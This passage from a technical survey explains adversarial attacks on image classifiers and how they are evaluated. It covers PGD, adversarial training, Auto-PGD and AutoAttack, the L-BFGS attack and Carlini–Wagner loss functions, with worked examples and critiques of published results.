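where the clipping function enforces the budget and the valid range together. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale they used steps of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. A budget of 16 therefore takes 20 steps, enough for any pixel to reach its limit, and costs 20 gradients where FGSM needs one.

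The second method, the iterative least-likely-class method, repeats the targeted step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It is meant to produce more interesting mistakes. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may succeed by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, whereas the least likely class for a picture of a dog might be an airplane.

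Repeated steps helped the targeted method far more than the basic iterative method. In their ImageNet training study, Kurakin and colleagues tested a standard Inception v3 that was 78.3% accurate on unaltered images. As the budget grew from 2 to 16, the model's accuracy fell only from 31.4% to 25.9% against the basic iterative method, but from 23.3% to 0.7% against the iterative least-likely-class method. Kurakin and colleagues found that the basic iterative method beat FGSM at budgets below 48, but larger budgets brought it no further gain. FGSM overtook it only by adding so much noise that people could no longer recognise the images either.

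Mądry and colleagues kept the signed step and identified the repeated procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained optimisation, so it could handle any set of allowed changes with a workable projection. They also ran it from many uniformly random starting points within the budget and counted the most damaging result.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" usually used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image, but not enough for a pixel that starts at one edge to reach the other, 0.6 away. Longer runs and more starts both made the attack stronger. The digit network trained to resist attack was 93.2% accurate against one run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one run of 100 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.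 Against FGSM it was 95.6% accurate.

### Training against the worst case

Training such a network means solving a problem with the attack inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the resulting loss low. If the true inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no allowed change fools the network on it, but a low loss at the point where an attack stops does not guarantee this.

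Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, replaced the images with the altered ones, and updated the weights as usual. One random start per image was enough, because the next pass through the data would draw a new one. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. Results depended heavily on network size. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, though they could learn to classify the unaltered digits well. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier trained ImageNet networks on repeated-step examples without any benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

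The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although the best attack changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the loss at a maximiser of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its assumptions don't hold in practice, because rectified linear units and max-pooling layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

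The gap matters because the argument needs a truly optimal inner solution. A merely good one can yield a zero direction and stall training, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out. Even an exact maximiser can produce a harmful update if it isn't unique. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises an argument by Latorre and colleagues that training on a single worst-case example can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose two changes to an image have losses $1 + w$ and $1 - w$, where $w$ is a weight currently at 0. Both are worst cases with loss 1. If the attack returns the first, the update lowers $w$, say to $-0.1$. The first loss drops to 0.9, but the second rises to 1.1, so the network is more vulnerable than before.

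### Networks trained on one step, attacked with many

Training on FGSM or least-likely-class examples replaces the inner maximisation with a single linear step. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the quality of this approximation by comparing the loss after one least-likely-class step with the loss an iterated attack reached. The ratio was 19% on a standard Inception v3 and 7% on the one Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples, so single-step training had made the approximation worse.

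The trained network had almost no resistance to repeated least-likely-class steps at a budget of 16, and it was only slightly more accurate than the standard network at smaller budgets. Kurakin and colleagues measured its accuracy as 29.1% at a budget of 2, 7.5% at 4 and 3.0% at 8, compared with 23.3%, 5.5% and 1.8% for the standard network.

On CIFAR-10 the result depends heavily on small details of the single step. *Fast is better than free* tested networks with a budget of 8/255 against a strong version of PGD, with 50 steps and ten random starts:

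| Examples used in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With the same shortcuts to speed up training, the seven-step version took 68.8 minutes and the single-step versions took about 12. Adding a random start to the single-step method recovers most of the robustness in less than a fifth of the time, but that robustness is lost again if the step is long enough to move every pixel to the edge of the budget.

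*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers an explanation that fits the table. A random start makes the total change shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. If each pixel moves by a uniformly random amount within the budget, the typical $L_2$ length is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%, of the length of a full FGSM change. If this explanation is right, a random start only postpones the problem, which should return when the budget grows. Consistent with this, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that random-start single-step training gave 43.17% accuracy under a strong combined attack at 8/255 and 0.00% at 12/255.

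### A hundred thousand random starts

PGD climbs to a nearby maximum of the loss, which is not guaranteed to be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues therefore examined how much the result depends on the starting point. They took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each, and continued every run until the loss levelled off. They did this on standard networks and on networks they had trained with PGD.

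The final losses for any one image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the PGD-trained networks. The runs ended about as far from each other as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two end points. This suggests many separate peaks of nearly equal height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

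The experiment is good evidence that one more random start would change little on those networks and images, but much weaker evidence about the true maximum. If 100,000 runs never reach a higher peak, one can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random starts lead to it. But a digit has 784 pixels, and a region that spans half of the allowed range in every pixel fills only $2^{-784}$ of the total volume, or about 1 part in $10^{236}$. Unless the gradients outside such a region lead into it, random starts will almost certainly not find it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

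Later attacks on the networks they released give some idea of how much PGD had missed. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the MNIST network's from 89.62% to 88.50%. Gowal and colleagues lowered the MNIST figure to 88.21% by tuning ordinary PGD. The original estimates were too high, but these attacks lowered them by at most three points. An attack that is universal among gradient methods is not necessarily the strongest overall, since on MNIST a random search that Croce and Hein ran without gradients left the network 88.56% accurate, compared with 90.57% for their improved version of PGD.

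Other networks don't have such a convenient loss surface. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied two defences that take little compute and add a penalty on the logits during training. They ran PGD on 1,000 test digits with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and varied the settings. The resulting accuracies are below.

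| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing had mostly made the maximum harder to find, which made it look like a modest but real defence under the default settings. On some digits, only a few starts led to a mistake, the opposite of the tight clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw. The figure in the last row still falls by seven points, so using 10,000 starts can still help even on a network trained with PGD.

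The starting point can matter even when the model is linear. Gowal and colleagues describe a linear classifier with one input and three classes, where one wrong class gains on the correct one as the input rises and the other gains as it falls. Only the second can overtake the correct class within the budget. An attack that always targets the wrong class closest to overtaking the correct one, starting at random, moves in the wrong direction half the time and then stays at that edge of the budget. At least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 75%.

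### When the step size is wrong

In the logit-squeezing experiment, taking more and longer steps from a single start accounted for a drop of more than 30 points. The one-dimensional example shows two ways a fixed step size can fail. With a step of 0.3, the attack moves from 0 to 0.3, where the slope is reversed, and then back to 0, so the margin alternates between 0.1 and 0.04 however many steps it takes. With ten steps of 0.005, the attack moves in the right direction but stops at $d = 0.05$, just short of success.

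Gowal and colleagues found that the common choice, signed steps of about a tenth of the budget with cross-entropy, was suboptimal on every dataset and network they had tested over the previous year. They preferred to start with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its steps to past gradients, and to cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again after three quarters. They said these values also need tuning for each case. This makes defences harder to compare, because a network's measured robustness then depends partly on how carefully the tester tuned the attack.

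Croce and Hein also criticize the standard scheme for ignoring how many steps remain and whether the loss is still rising. In their tests the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so reporting that an attack ran for 1,000 steps could be almost meaningless.

### Auto-PGD

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, leaves the attacker one number to choose, the total number of iterations $N$. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. Each iteration first computes an ordinary projected step, $z_{k+1}$, and then blends it with the previous movement:

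$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the images that satisfy both the budget and the box constraint. The second term is momentum, which damps sudden changes of direction while the steps are large.

The algorithm decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With $N = 100$, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long early intervals let the attack explore with large steps, and the intervals then shorten because it takes fewer iterations to tell whether small steps are working.

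The step size is halved at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a step that overshoots, and the second detects cycles in which the loss often rises but never exceeds its previous maximum. After every halving, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far, because shorter steps make the search more local.

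On the one-dimensional example, without the momentum term, the initial step of 0.6 first takes $d$ from 0 to the edge at 0.3. $d$ then bounces between $-0.3$ and 0.3, so only about half of the iterations raise the loss. The algorithm therefore halves the step to 0.3 and resumes from $d = 0.3$, the best point so far. $d$ now bounces between 0 and 0.3, as it did with the fixed step, and again only about half of the iterations raise the loss. The algorithm halves the step again, to 0.15, and the next step from $d = 0.3$ lands on $d = 0.15$. The margin there is $-0.065$, so the attack succeeds without anyone choosing a step size.

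Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes each, on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ happened to work best. The average gain was small, with 54.00% accuracy remaining under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest single PGD setting. Changing the loss function made a larger difference, of about five points. The main benefit of the adaptive rule is that it slightly outperforms tuned PGD without needing to be tuned.

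### AutoAttack and current evaluations

A good step rule does not help if the gradient is uninformative. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with a loss built from differences of logits. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack, which succeeds on an image if any of the four does. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one that uses the logit-based loss to target nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, so it belongs with the minimum-distance methods. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs only the network's output scores. Each run of a gradient attack takes 100 iterations, so the two Auto-PGD attacks alone can require 1,000 gradients per image.

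On 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. No single attack in the ensemble was best on every network. The logit-based Auto-PGD was usually best on colour images, while Square Attack was best or joint best on all nine MNIST networks. Croce and Hein propose the ensemble as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

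Six years later, AutoAttack still has that role. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for comparing robust classifiers. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) both call it a standard for evaluation. Researchers naturally speak well of tools they adopt, and three papers are not a survey of the field. Both 2026 papers mention that AutoAttack is parameter-free, so the developers of the defence being tested have nothing to tune.

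Evaluations under the same name can still differ. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the full ensemble on 1,024 validation images. At a true accuracy of around 50%, a random sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, larger than many of the gaps between published defences. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images, omits FAB and cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40, on the grounds that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early.

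Leaving out FAB may be harmless for those particular networks, though it was the strongest single component on a few of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. The shorter run matters more than it seems to, because Auto-PGD sets its checkpoints as fractions of the total number of steps. With 40 steps, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 9 instead of 22, so the attack has much less time to explore before it can start shrinking its step. *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists uneven computing budgets like this among the reasons published robustness tests remain unreliable.

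## Minimising distance and loss together: the L-BFGS attack

PGD needs a budget set in advance, and a successful run doesn't show how much smaller the change could have been. In the L-BFGS attack, named after its optimiser, the attacker chooses a wrong label and the optimiser finds how large the change has to be. Szegedy and colleagues introduced this original surrogate-objective method in 2013, a year before FGSM.

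### From a condition to a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues start from the targeted minimum-distance problem under $L_2$, the search for the shortest change $\delta$ that gives the image the label $t$. The condition on the label has no useful derivative, so they replace it with the loss for the target class and add that loss to a weighted distance:

$$\min_{\delta} \; b\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

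The loss term moves the image towards class $t$, while the distance term keeps it close to the original. No single value of $b$ is certain to produce the label $t$, so the attacker solves the problem for several values and, of the resulting images classified as $t$, keeps the one closest to the original.

The original formula has the unsquared distance, with the weight written as $c$. Carlini and Wagner, and Xu and colleagues, square the distance when they restate the attack. Since $c$ now usually means a weight on the misclassification term, using $b$ here avoids a clash. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) use $b$ for the same purpose in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*.

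### Which weight gives the closest example

A larger $b$ makes distance more expensive, so the solution stays closer to the original image. To prove it, let $D_1$ and $L_1$ be the squared distance and loss of the best solution at weight $b_1$, and $D_2$ and $L_2$ those at a larger weight $b_2$. Each solution is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

$$b_1 D_1 + L_1 \le b_1 D_2 + L_2, \qquad b_2 D_2 + L_2 \le b_2 D_1 + L_1$$

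Adding the two inequalities gives $(b_2 - b_1)(D_2 - D_1) \le 0$, so $D_2$ is no larger than $D_1$. The closest adversarial example that the method can find therefore comes from the largest weight at which the attack still succeeds.

Szegedy and colleagues describe the search the other way round, as a line search for "the minimum $c > 0$" at which the solution has the target label. This doesn't work when the weight is on the distance. As the weight shrinks towards zero, distance adds almost nothing to the objective, and the image moves as far as needed to minimise the loss. The search would have no smallest successful weight to find and would move towards the largest changes.

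The phrase does make sense if the weight multiplies the loss. Dividing the objective by $b$ leaves its solution unchanged and gives $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,L(x+\delta,t)$ with $c = 1/b$, so the largest successful $b$ corresponds to the smallest successful $c$. The very small changes that Szegedy and colleagues reported suggest that they searched in the right direction but described it wrongly.

The mix-up persists in later accounts. Wiyatno and colleagues put the weight on the distance but tell the attacker to increase that weight until the attack succeeds, although each increase holds the image closer to the original. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, put the weight on the loss and look for the lowest value that works. Carlini and Wagner do the same in their own attack, which also replaces cross-entropy with another function.

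Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) still weight the distance in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They minimise $1/L(x+\delta, y) + \kappa\|\delta\|_p$ and find $\kappa$ by binary search. Their attack is untargeted, so it has to raise the loss of the correct class. Taking the reciprocal turns this into a minimisation whose loss term can't fall below zero. They also explicitly require some wrong class to score higher than the correct one, because the loss can be high when the network is merely undecided among all the classes.

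### Three weights on the three-pixel classifier

The linear classifier from the earlier sections has a margin of 0.6 at $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and its weight vector $(2,-1,2)$ has length 3. The best change of length $r$ points opposite to the weights and leaves a margin of $0.6 - 3r$. The cross-entropy of the wrong class is $\log(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so the attacker minimises

$$b\,r^2 + \log\!\left(1 + e^{0.6-3r}\right)$$

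Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2br = \frac{3}{1+e^{3r-0.6}}$$

The left side is the pull back towards the original image, and the right side is the pull of the loss. At the boundary, $r = 0.20$ and the right side is 1.5, so $b = 1.5/0.4 = 3.75$.

| Weight on distance, $b$ | Same weight placed on loss, $1/b$ | Distance | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.34 | Fails |
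| 3.75 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0 | Tie, on the boundary |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.80 | Succeeds, too far away |

A weight slightly below 3.75 changes the label at a distance just over 0.20, the exact minimum for this classifier. A weight of 1 more than doubles the distance because cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed. Ozbulak and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss approaches zero only as the network becomes confident in the target class. With a weight below about 0.13, the image moves to the corner $(0, 1, 0)$, at a distance of 0.87, which is where a literal search for the smallest $b$ would end.

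The original formula uses the unsquared distance, so the pull back toward the starting image is a constant $b$ instead of $2br$. The image then moves only if $b$ is below 1.94, and it reaches the boundary at $b = 1.5$. Both versions lead to the same closest adversarial example, but at different values of $b$, so these values can't be compared between versions.

### What the optimiser does

A gradient gives the slope of the objective but not how far to step. Newton's method gets the step length from the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For an image with $n$ pixel values, the full table of curvatures has $n^2$ entries. Tabacof and Valle attacked a network with 146,523 inputs, for which the table would have more than 21 billion entries.

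L-BFGS, which Xu and colleagues credit to Liu and Nocedal (1989), estimates the curvature from gradients it has already computed. After each step it records the change in the image and the change in the gradient. It keeps only the most recent pairs of changes, which is why the L stands for "limited memory". Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, or about 4.4 million numbers for their largest network.

In one dimension, estimating the curvature takes a single division. In the example with $b = 3.75$, the slope of the objective is $-1.94$ at $r = 0$ and $-0.97$ at $r = 0.1$. The slope rises by about 0.96 over a distance of 0.1, so the estimated curvature is 9.6. If the slope keeps rising at that rate, it will reach zero after another $0.97/9.6 \approx 0.10$. The next step is to $r \approx 0.201$, almost exactly at the minimum, without anyone choosing a step size.

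The box-constrained version, L-BFGS-B, also takes a lower and an upper limit for every variable. At each iteration it follows the downhill direction and holds any pixel that reaches 0 or 1 at that limit. It then uses the curvature estimate to improve the remaining pixels within their limits. A held pixel can move again in a later iteration. Every image it produces is valid, so the attacker doesn't need to clip the result.

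An outer loop runs this optimiser with different weights on the loss. Tabacof and Valle start with a tiny weight and double it until the attack succeeds. They then use bisection, which repeatedly halves the range between a weight that fails and one that succeeds by testing its midpoint. On the three-pixel classifier, doubling might try 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the first success. Bisection between 0 and 0.4 then tries 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.275. The last of these succeeds at a distance of 0.205, after eight optimisations in all. Each one starts from an earlier solution to save time, but Tabacof and Valle allow up to 150 iterations per optimisation, so eight could still take 1,200 iterations. Each iteration needs at least one gradient, whereas FGSM needs only one for the whole attack.

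### Exact for convex losses, approximate for networks

Szegedy and colleagues state that the penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With two classes, the target class wins exactly when its cross-entropy is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the exact problem is to minimise the distance while keeping the loss at or below that threshold. For a convex loss, Lagrange multiplier theory guarantees that the penalised problem has the same solution at some weight. In the three-pixel example that weight is 3.75.

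With three or more classes, a convex loss doesn't guarantee that the penalty method finds the shortest successful change, because no single value of the loss separates success from failure. Suppose the target's logit is fixed at 0, the correct class has logit $0.6 - 3\delta_1$, and a third class has logit $-1 - 3\delta_2$. The cross-entropy of the target is convex here, and the shortest change that makes the target's logit equal to the correct class's is $(0.2, 0)$. But the loss also falls when the third class loses probability, so the penalty method increases $\delta_2$ as well. The largest weight on the distance term that still succeeds is about 3.25, which gives $(0.2, 0.061)$. This change has length 0.209, about 5% more than necessary.

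Deep networks do not have convex losses, and this causes two further errors. L-BFGS can settle in a valley that isn't the lowest. And even a perfect optimiser may never return the closest example, whatever the weight. Take a two-class network and compare three images:

- the original, at distance 0, with a target-class loss of 1.0
- a close adversarial image at distance 0.2, with a loss of 0.68
- a farther one at distance 0.3, with a loss of 0.1

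The close image has a lower total than the original only if $b$ is below 8, and a lower total than the farther image only if $b$ is above 11.6. No weight satisfies both conditions. The search ends just below $b = 10$ and returns the image at 0.3.

Measurements confirm that the relevant regions are not convex. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at 50 points on the decision boundaries of networks trained on CIFAR-10. At each point, the boundary bends inward in some directions and outward in others, so the regions on either side can't be convex.

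Dropping the fixed target makes the problem harder even for a linear model, as Tabacof and Valle point out. A linear classifier assigns each label to a convex region of images, so the images with any wrong label form a union of several such regions, which need not be convex and may not touch. An exact untargeted attack would have to try every wrong class. Tabacof and Valle thought this would take too much computation on ImageNet, so they chose the target class at random.

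### The 2013 measurements

Szegedy and colleagues reported distances as an average distortion, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2 / n}$, which is the $L_2$ length divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit image, a distortion of 0.058 is an $L_2$ length of about 1.6. The table gives the distortion that reduced each network's accuracy on its own MNIST training images to 0%, alongside the error that random Gaussian noise caused.

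| Network | Error, unaltered images | Distortion for 100% error | Error, noise of 0.1 | Error, noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay $10^{-4}$ | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, weight decay $10^{-2}$ | 10% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
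| Autoencoder with 400 units | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Noise of 0.3 raised no network's error by more than nine percentage points, although it is more than twice as large as any of the crafted changes. The crafted changes were no larger on digits outside a network's training set. For three networks trained on halves of the training set, the average distortion required on test digits was 0.058 to 0.062.

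Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made the linear classifiers harder to fool but much less accurate. The strongest setting more than doubled the distortion needed to fool them and raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. The penalty must have changed the relative sizes of the weights, because shrinking every weight and bias by the same factor leaves the decision boundaries where they were.

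On AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. This is about a tenth of the figure for digits. But AlexNet takes about 150,000 input values, so the total change has an $L_2$ length of about 2.5, which is larger than for most of the digit networks.

Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, repeated the MNIST experiment with 300 adversarial examples per network and found the same pattern but larger distances. The distances were 0.123, 0.178 and 0.278 for the three linear classifiers, close to double the original figures, and 0.086 and 0.087 for the two networks with hidden layers. The networks differed somewhat from those of 2013; for example, the hidden layers used rectified linear units instead of sigmoid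 units. But the weakest-decay linear classifier had nearly the same test error as its counterpart, 7.9% against 7.4%, so a less thorough search over the weight may account for part of the difference. Bell also measured a distance of 0.0107 over 112 examples on VGG16, another ImageNet network.

### Too slow to train on

Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of their adversarial examples into the MNIST training set, continually replacing a random part of the pool. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also altered the outputs of the hidden layers and used the altered outputs to train the layers above.

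They did not extend this to larger networks. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2013 paper, said the slow constrained optimisation inside the training loop had made extensive experiments difficult. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed the attack on a laptop without GPU acceleration. On a small fully connected network, L-BFGS took more than 2 seconds per MNIST digit and FGSM took 10 milliseconds. At that speed, one pass over the 60,000 training digits takes more than 33 hours with L-BFGS and 10 minutes with FGSM. Training needs many passes, and the examples have to be regenerated as the weights change. On a CIFAR-10 network, L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds per image, or about a month for a single pass over 50,000 images. Faster hardware would speed up both attacks, but L-BFGS was 140 to 280 times slower than FGSM on the four networks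 they timed.

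## Which function should stand in for misclassification

The L-BFGS attack replaces the requirement that the label change with the target label's cross-entropy, but cross-entropy keeps falling long after the label has changed. Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions in the same minimum-distance attack, and the choice affected both how often the attack succeeded and how much the image had to change. The choice also matters in loss-ascent attacks.

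### What the function has to do

Carlini and Wagner require that $f(x') \le 0$ exactly when the network gives $x'$ the target label, and they minimise $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$ for several values of the penalty weight $c$. This requirement fixes only where $f$ changes sign, so the many functions that satisfy it can have very different slopes between the original image and the boundary.

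Five of the seven candidates use the softmax probabilities, and the other two use the logits that feed the softmax. The logit versions depend on the target margin, which is the largest other logit minus the target's logit. This margin is zero when the two logits are equal, and with two classes it is the ordinary margin. Two of the seven candidates use the softplus function, $\log(1+e^u)$, for smoothing and subtract $\log 2$ so that the result is zero at $u = 0$.

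The test used 1,000 random MNIST cases. For each case and each function, the attack ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 optimiser steps per round. The figures below are for randomly chosen target classes and use a change of variables that keeps every pixel valid.

| Function | What the attacker minimises | Mean $L_2$ distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Cross-entropy of the target | 4.35 | 100% |
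| $f_2$ | Largest other probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| $f_3$ | The same difference of probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| $f_4$ | Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| $f_5$ | A logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| $f_6$ | Target margin, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| $f_7$ | Target margin, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

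Among the four functions that always succeeded, the clipped target margin $f_6$ gave the shortest changes and cross-entropy the longest, about 25% longer. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer of all seven, which is hard to reconcile with the success rates, since the other three functions failed on roughly half the cases. The average distances cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for $f_2$, the lowest in the column, leaves out the 56% of cases that $f_2$ couldn't solve. When the attacker had to reach the hardest of the nine wrong classes, $f_2$ succeeded 18% of the time and cross-entropy succeeded every time.

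This experiment may have recorded squared distances, so its distances are safer to compare with each other than with figures from elsewhere. The same paper later reports average distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for its finished attack on MNIST, for the easiest, a random and the hardest target. The corresponding entries for $f_6$ in this experiment are 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03, whose square roots are close to those averages, at 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46. If the distances are squared, cross-entropy's changes were about 12% longer than the clipped margin's, rather than 25%.

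### Two formulas that cannot be right as printed

The printed $f_1$ is $-\text{loss} + 1$, where the loss is the target's cross-entropy. Minimising it would raise that loss and drive the image away from the target, so the sign is evidently wrong. Correcting the sign isn't enough, because the resulting function, $\text{loss} - 1$, is at most zero when the target's probability is at least $1/e$, or about 0.37. With ten classes, the target can be the predicted class with a probability of 0.2, and another class can be predicted even when the target has 0.4. The function $f_4$ has a milder form of the same defect, since a probability of 0.5 is sufficient but not necessary for the target to be predicted.

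The printed $f_5$ is $-\log(2p_t - 2)$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. Since $p_t$ is at most 1, the logarithm's argument is never positive and the function is undefined everywhere. The simplest fix is $-\log(2p_t)$, which is zero at $p_t = 0.5$. But this equals the cross-entropy minus $\log 2$, so it has the same gradient as a corrected $f_1$. The two should therefore lead to the same images, yet the table has 4.35 for one and 3.58 for the other. Either the experiment used a different formula for one of them, or the difference came from how the code computed them. The table is therefore weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it appears.

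### Why one penalty weight does not suit a probability

Carlini and Wagner explain the poor results by measuring how the target's logit changes along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. For the first 1,000 test images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability must therefore follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary.

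A two-class example shows what this does to the choice of $c$. Suppose the margin is 12 and falls by 60 for each unit of distance $r$, so the boundary is at $r = 0.20$. The target's probability $p_t$ starts at about 0.000006, where its slope with respect to $r$ is about 0.0004. At the boundary the slope is 15. With $f_4$, the attacker minimises $r^2 + c\,(0.5 - p_t)^+$, where the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The distance term pushes $r$ down with strength $2r$, and the other term pushes it up with strength $c$ times the slope.

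With $c = 1$, the gradients of the penalty and distance terms balance at $r \approx 0.0002$, so the image barely moves. Gradient descent crosses the flat stretch only if $c$ is above about 33. Near the boundary, a weight of 0.027 would be enough to balance the distance term, so any weight that crosses the flat stretch is more than 1,000 times too large there. This does little harm when there is only one direction to move in, but a real image has hundreds. While the penalty dominates, the optimiser moves in whichever directions raise the target's probability fastest, and the distance term has almost no effect.

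The target margin avoids this problem. Its slope in this example stays at 60 all the way to the boundary, so any $c$ above 0.0067 moves the image there.

The measured imbalance is far larger than in this example. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million. The average weight their search selected for $f_4$ was $10^6$.

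### Where that explanation stops

The passage that explains all this moves back and forth between $f_1$ and $f_4$ and treats their gradients as alike. They are not alike. The gradient of the target's cross-entropy is

$$\sum_{i \ne t} p_i \left(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_t\right)$$

At the original image, one class $r$ has nearly all the probability, so the sum is close to $\nabla Z_r - \nabla Z_t$, the gradient of the target margin. Ozbulak and colleagues prove this as part of a theorem about targeted attacks. Cross-entropy and the clipped margin therefore start off in the same direction with the same strength. The flat start does affect $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$, the three functions that failed about half the time. It explains those failures well, but not the longer distances under cross-entropy.

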